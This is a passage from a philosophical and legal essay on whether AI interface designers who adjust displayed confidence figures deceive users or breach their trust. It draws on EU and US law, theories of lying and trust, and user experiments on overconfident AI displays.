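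Gains and losses matter more under the separate American ban on unfair practices. As the Federal Reserve summarises it, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A regulator could then weigh the well-calibrated user's 5 lost answers against the overconfident user's 10 extra ones. A belief-neutral shift that misled nobody could be unlawful only as an unfair practice, and a few misdated paintings would hardly count as substantial injury.

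The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also requires both a misleading element and a likely effect on the consumer's decision. Under Article 6, a practice must contain false information or be likely to deceive the average consumer even with correct information, and it must be likely to cause a "transactional decision" that the consumer would not otherwise have taken. Amendments that took effect in September 2026 added rules on matters such as environmental claims but kept this structure. False information satisfies the first requirement, so a regulator might not have to show that the sceptical user, who reads 93% as 80%, believed anything false. The second requirement is harder to meet because transactional decisions concern buying, paying for, keeping or giving up a product, or using a contractual right. Accepting "Baroque" is not one of these, though renewing a subscription because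 the figures look impressive would be. The Directive protects only consumers, so it does not cover museum staff at work.

The prohibition in Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, requires still more. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must aim to materially distort someone's behaviour, or actually do so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines tie deceptive techniques to false or misleading information, so a changed decision alone does not make a technique deceptive. But a manipulative technique can satisfy the test instead.

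| Legal test | Misleading element | Changed decision | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, deception | Required: likely to mislead reasonable consumers | Also required, if only likely | Presumed from the changed decision |
| EU Directive, Article 6 | Required: false information, or likely to deceive | Also required, if only likely | Not required |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Required, unless the technique is subliminal or manipulative | Also required | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |

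The AI Act distinguishes between the two users only when the stakes are high. Suppose the system reads medical scans instead of dating paintings, with the same accuracy. An overconfident doctor who defers to the 93% figure makes 10 fewer mistakes per 100 scans, while a well-calibrated doctor who defers to it makes 5 more. Article 5 covers significant harm to other people as well as to the person whose behaviour the system distorts, so harm to the well-calibrated doctor's patients could bring the display within the ban.

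## Whether deception is a breach of trust

The overconfident user in the painting case gets 10 more answers right per 100 when the display shows 93%. On learning that the model had estimated 80%, this user might still protest, "But I trusted that number." The complaint is that the designer invited the user to rely on the figure and then abused that reliance. It isn't about a loss, and it doesn't obviously depend on a false belief.

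### Guaranteeing what you say

Thomas Carson builds this idea into his definition of lying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that people lie if they make a false statement that they don't believe, in a context where they warrant its truth. To warrant a statement is to promise, openly or by implication, that it is true. A liar betrays others by inviting them to rely on this promise for a statement the liar doesn't believe.

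On Carson's account, lying doesn't require an intention to deceive. In one of his examples, a student who has cheated denies it to a dean who never punishes anyone without a confession. The student doesn't care whether the dean believes the denial, but has still lied. By contrast, two hardened negotiators who each expect the other to misstate their limits aren't lying when they do so, because neither is guaranteeing that what they say is true.

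A screen that shows "model confidence: 88%" when the model estimated 80% closely fits Carson's definition of lying, because the statement is false, the designer knows it, and the label implies a guarantee. The correcting shift would then be a lie, even though it gives the user an accurate view of the system. The designer could withdraw the guarantee with a clear note such as "We adjust these figures to suit how people read them."

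Paul Faulkner looks instead at what the speaker intends. In his sense, telling people something means intending them to believe it because they recognise that you want them to. Liars do this with something they think is false, so their victims have to take their word for it. According to an abstract of Faulkner's *What Is Wrong with Lying?* on PhilPeople, lying can manipulate people in this way because telling them something invites their trust, and trust can be a reason to believe.

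Faulkner's definition might not cover the designer. If the designer wants users to read 88% as 80% and doesn't care whether they form any view about what the model computed, then the designer has not told them, in Faulkner's sense, that the model estimated 88%.

Both accounts define lying and help explain what is wrong with it, but neither implies that every deception is a breach of trust. Carson's separate definition of deceiving requires a false belief, and Chisholm and Feehan hold that a breach of faith distinguishes lying from other kinds of deception.

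### Abusing communication

Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, offers a theory of one thing that can be wrong with deceiving people, but doesn't define deception. Suppose you want your neighbour to believe, falsely, that there are foxes about. You could say that you saw some last night, say "I never realised we have foxes," or scatter the neighbour's rubbish over the lawn while they sleep. All three are meant to create the same false belief, but Barber counts only the two remarks as dishonest.

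For Barber, dishonesty is expressing something you know to be untrue, whether you state it or only hint at it. Expressing something requires a kind of openness, because you must intend someone to recognise that you are doing it. The same is true of asking the time or making a promise, but not of dropping litter.

Barber thinks this difference in method matters morally. Taking a neighbour's unused bicycle at night is different from asking for it, even if you end up with the same bicycle, because theft breaks a rule that ownership depends on. In the same way, dishonesty breaks a rule that communication depends on. Barber doesn't claim that dishonesty is always worse than other deception. Planting false clues may be worse, because the victim can't trace the error to an unreliable speaker.

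On this account, the label "model confidence: 88%" is dishonest if the designer intends users to recognise it as a report of the model's confidence. It doesn't matter whether users believe the report or the designer wants them to. This avoids two difficulties with false-belief definitions, which require showing what each user believed and whether the designer intended that belief. Setting an answer in larger type isn't dishonest, because it doesn't express anything untrue.

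Deception can also occur without dishonesty. In another of Barber's examples, a speaker wants to keep a guest away from a party and knows that the guest thinks all philosophers are obnoxious. The speaker truthfully says that the host is a charming philosopher, and leaves the guest to conclude wrongly that the host is obnoxious. A designer who truthfully reports 80% confidence, hoping that a user will underrate the system, does much the same.

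*On the morality of deception* holds that lying to patients abuses their trust, while intentionally deceiving them in other ways may not, though it probably will in a culture that values autonomy highly. Patricia Greenspan notes that philosophers also explain why manipulation is wrong by saying that it violates trust. If they are right, showing that the designer violated users' trust would not establish that the designer deceived them.

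### Two meanings of trust

Trusting a source can mean believing that it is reliable. In this sense, a user who reads 88% as 80% trusts the system exactly as much as it deserves, and the overshooting shift makes the user trust it too much. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2015), in *Developing automated deceptions and the impact on trust*, ask whether software developers use deception to gain our trust. A designer who planned an overshooting shift would be doing this. But if trust is only a belief about reliability, manipulating it means making that belief inaccurate, which accuracy-based definitions of deception already cover.

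Trust can also mean depending on someone while expecting them to deal openly with you. Alan Strudler's distinction between being credible and being trustworthy helps separate the two meanings. Kant imagined a thief who grabs a victim by the throat and asks where the money is. Strudler argues that the thief can find the victim's answer credible without regarding the victim as trustworthy, because the threat of violence gives the victim a motive to tell the truth. Similarly, a user might believe a company's figures without expecting the company to be open about how it produces them, because bad figures would drive customers away.

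O'Neil's *Betraying Trust* (2017) gives an account of the richer kind of trust. Suppose Sara promises to feed Andy's laboratory mice while he is at a conference, and he trusts her to do it. If she gets a colleague to feed them instead, the mice are fine and Andy loses nothing. On this account she has still betrayed his trust, because he trusted her to do that particular thing.

The correcting shift is similar. The designer gives the user an accurate view of the system by showing a different number from the one the label describes. A user who trusted the designer to show the model's own estimate could therefore have a complaint even if all their beliefs about accuracy are correct.

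O'Neil sets demanding conditions for a complaint of breached trust. The user must actually trust the designer, the designer must know it, and the designer must also have broken some other obligation, such as a promise. In O'Neil's example, Sara promises Andy that she will feed the mice and then doesn't. Andy's trust doesn't create her duty to feed them, but it honours her by expecting her to keep her word, so her failure adds an insult to the broken promise.

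The original reason why the designer should show the model's estimate must therefore be something other than a betrayal of trust, most plausibly the label. If the screen called the number a "suggested weight" and the designer had no other duty to show the estimate, users who trusted the designer to show it might be disappointed, but on O'Neil's account they would not be betrayed.

Someone who thinks deception requires a false belief could reply that the richer kind of trust contains one, because the user wrongly expects the designer to be open. This is correct on O'Neil's account, where trust that someone can betray includes an expectation that they will do what they should. But *Trusting What Ought to Happen* (Tallant, 2022) defines trust without that expectation. On its definition, you trust someone to do something if and only if you believe they ought to do it and you rely on them to do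 it.

On that definition, a user could rightly believe that the designer ought to show the model's estimate, and rely on this, without having a view on whether the designer will. After a correcting shift, all of this user's beliefs could be true, and the designer would still have let them down. This is the clearest case of a breach of trust without a false belief. But Sara would let Andy down in the same way if she forgot his mice, and nobody would say she had deceived him. So the breach is a separate complaint against the designer and doesn't establish deception.

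Some accounts of trust require you to think that the other person will respond to the fact that you depend on them. Nickel (2012), in *Trust and Testimony*, argues that this isn't essential. If so, users can trust the people behind a confidence figure without having met them or supposing that those people care about them in particular.

### What happened when researchers warned users

Li and colleagues' 2024 experiments give early evidence of how trust changes when people learn that an AI's confidence figures are wrong. Participants judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They did 10 practice tasks with the AI's advice, rated their trust in it, and then did 30 more tasks without learning the results.

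In the first experiment, described earlier, most people failed to notice that an AI was overconfident. They were no better at noticing underconfidence. Only 29% noticed it in an AI that showed an average confidence of 60% but was right 70% of the time. People adopted this AI's advice 40% of the time, compared with 57% for a calibrated AI, and it improved their accuracy by 6.5 points instead of 11.9. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in their average trust in the AI's confidence figures, predictions or overall ability.

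The second experiment recruited another 126 people and gave them help. Before the practice tasks, a message told them whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and explained what that meant. They also learned the correct answer after each practice task, and saw the AI's overall accuracy at the end of the practice. This time 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognised the problem, up from 26%. "Disuse" in the table is the researchers' measure of how often people rejected correct advice, and "misuse" is their measure of how often people accepted wrong advice:

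| Average result | Calibrated AI, no help | Calibrated AI, with help | Overconfident AI, no help | Overconfident AI, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the confidence figures | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the predictions | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Advice adopted | 57% | 59% | 70% | 46% |
| Misuse | 28% | 29% | 41% | 32% |
| Disuse | 73% | 73% | 73% | 80% |
| Gain in accuracy | 11.9 points | 12.5 points | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

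The help made people with the overconfident AI less likely to accept bad advice but more likely to reject good advice, so their accuracy hardly changed. Among people with the calibrated AI, the help had no significant effect on trust, so explaining calibration did not by itself make people lose trust.

People who knew that the figures were too high understandably lost trust in them, but they also lost trust in the AI's predictions, which were as accurate as those of the calibrated AI. The researchers suggest that people judge computers as they judge colleagues, and find overconfidence arrogant. The message may also have contributed, because it illustrated overconfidence with an AI that was right "merely 70% of the time", while the message about calibration described one that was right 80% of the time. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because trust in the predictions also fell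 among people with the underconfident AI, whose message described an AI that was right 90% of the time.

These results are weaker evidence about the painting case than they seem. Participants were told that the AI was overconfident, but not that a designer had changed its figures. They were also told before the first task, so none of them learned something unwelcome about a system they already trusted.

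Participants in Li and Steyvers' 2026 experiment learned from results alone to correct for an overconfident display, and they still accepted most of its right answers. A warning followed by only ten results may therefore produce more distrust than longer experience would. In the 2025 experiments by Nizri and colleagues, adjusting the figures did not significantly change trust ratings. Neither study measured how trust changed when people learned that someone had deliberately altered the figures.

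### What a loss of trust would show

Suppose a company admitted to adjusting its figures and users then trusted it less. Some might have learned that they were wrong about the model's estimate. Others might never have thought about the estimate but dislike being steered, much as people in experiments by Lupoli and colleagues resented lies based on assumptions about their interests. Some might have no complaint but be unsure how to read the figures now.

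Even a strong feeling of betrayal would not establish that trust had been breached. As O'Neil points out, explaining why people feel betrayed is different from explaining how someone betrayed them. People's reactions also vary. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* quotes the philosopher Annette Baier's remark that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed", and criticizes most of the literature for ignoring the difference between betrayal and being let down. A single question about trust would not distinguish these reactions.

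An experiment could separate some of these explanations. After people had used a system for a while, researchers would tell one group that the designer had raised a number labelled "model confidence", a second that the designer had raised a number labelled "suggested weight", and a third that the designer had used larger type to make people follow the advice. If trust fell equally in all three groups, the most likely explanation would be that people dislike being steered. If it fell much further in the first group, the false label itself would seem to matter.

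The researchers could then have the company promise not to adjust its figures again. The psychologist Maurice Schweitzer told Wharton Magazine that a chief executive's promise to change can help trust recover faster, provided nobody has caught the executive lying before. If the promise restored trust in the group that saw larger type but not in the group that saw the false label, users would seem to be treating the label as a lie.

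Even if trust didn't fall, that wouldn't clear the designer. In *Prosocial Lies*, Levine and Schweitzer (2015) report four experiments in which lies meant to help others could increase trust. They argue that earlier research had blamed deception for harm that may have come from selfishness. Users who learned that the designer had raised the figure for their benefit might trust the designer more, even though the label had deceived them.

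Li and colleagues ask whether designers should be allowed to adjust confidence figures with good intentions, or whether the figures must always match the AI's accuracy. They leave the question open and call for an industry standard. A rule that required only this match would forbid showing 88% for answers that are right 80% of the time, even if users interpreted it accurately. It would also allow a designer to replace a poorly calibrated estimate with a more accurate number, even under the label "model confidence".

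### Deceiving people who don't trust you

Deception is not always a breach of trust, because people can deceive those who distrust them. Augustine's treacherous man relies on his friend's distrust to deceive him. In a more elaborate example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a swindler wants a man who distrusts her to buy shares in Cadbury. She gets an accomplice he trusts to tell him that Kraft is about to bid for the company and that the swindler thinks this is false. She then tells him herself that Kraft is about to bid. He concludes that she is trying to fool him but has her facts wrong, so he believes that Kraft will bid.

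The accomplice has clearly breached the man's trust, so this case is a weaker objection than Augustine's. But the swindler's statement helps to deceive the man only because he distrusts her. On accounts that require a liar to invite trust, she hasn't lied. Carson objects to Chisholm and Feehan's account because it implies that notoriously dishonest people can't lie to anyone they know distrusts them. The encyclopedia replies that Carson's own definition seems to have the same result, since speakers can't guarantee a statement to people they know will think it untruthful.

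One reply, based on Simpson's description of lying, is that a liar only has to invite trust, not receive it. That covers a suspicious user whom the designer hopes to win over. But if the designer chose 93% because the sceptical user would read it as 80%, the designer is relying on that user's distrust, so the reply doesn't cover this case.

O'Neil has a different answer for professionals such as lawyers and doctors. A lawyer can still betray a client who distrusts them, though not betray the client's trust, because the lawyer's duties don't depend on that trust. The same could be true of a medical system whose designers had a professional duty to report its estimates accurately.

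Barber's account doesn't depend on the listener's trust either. Suppose an acquaintance doubts everything you say, and for amusement you claim to be a lighthouse keeper. You expect the acquaintance not to believe you, but you have still lied. Barber thinks the rule against dishonesty matters most when people are in conflict, and borrows the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's example of the white flag in war. Enemies may have little reason to trust each other, but each still has a duty not to misuse the flag.

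This is the best reply for a critic of the designer, but the critic can then no longer explain the wrong as a breach of trust. The sceptical user can object that the label "model confidence: 93%" was untrue, but cannot claim a breach of trust because they did not trust the number.
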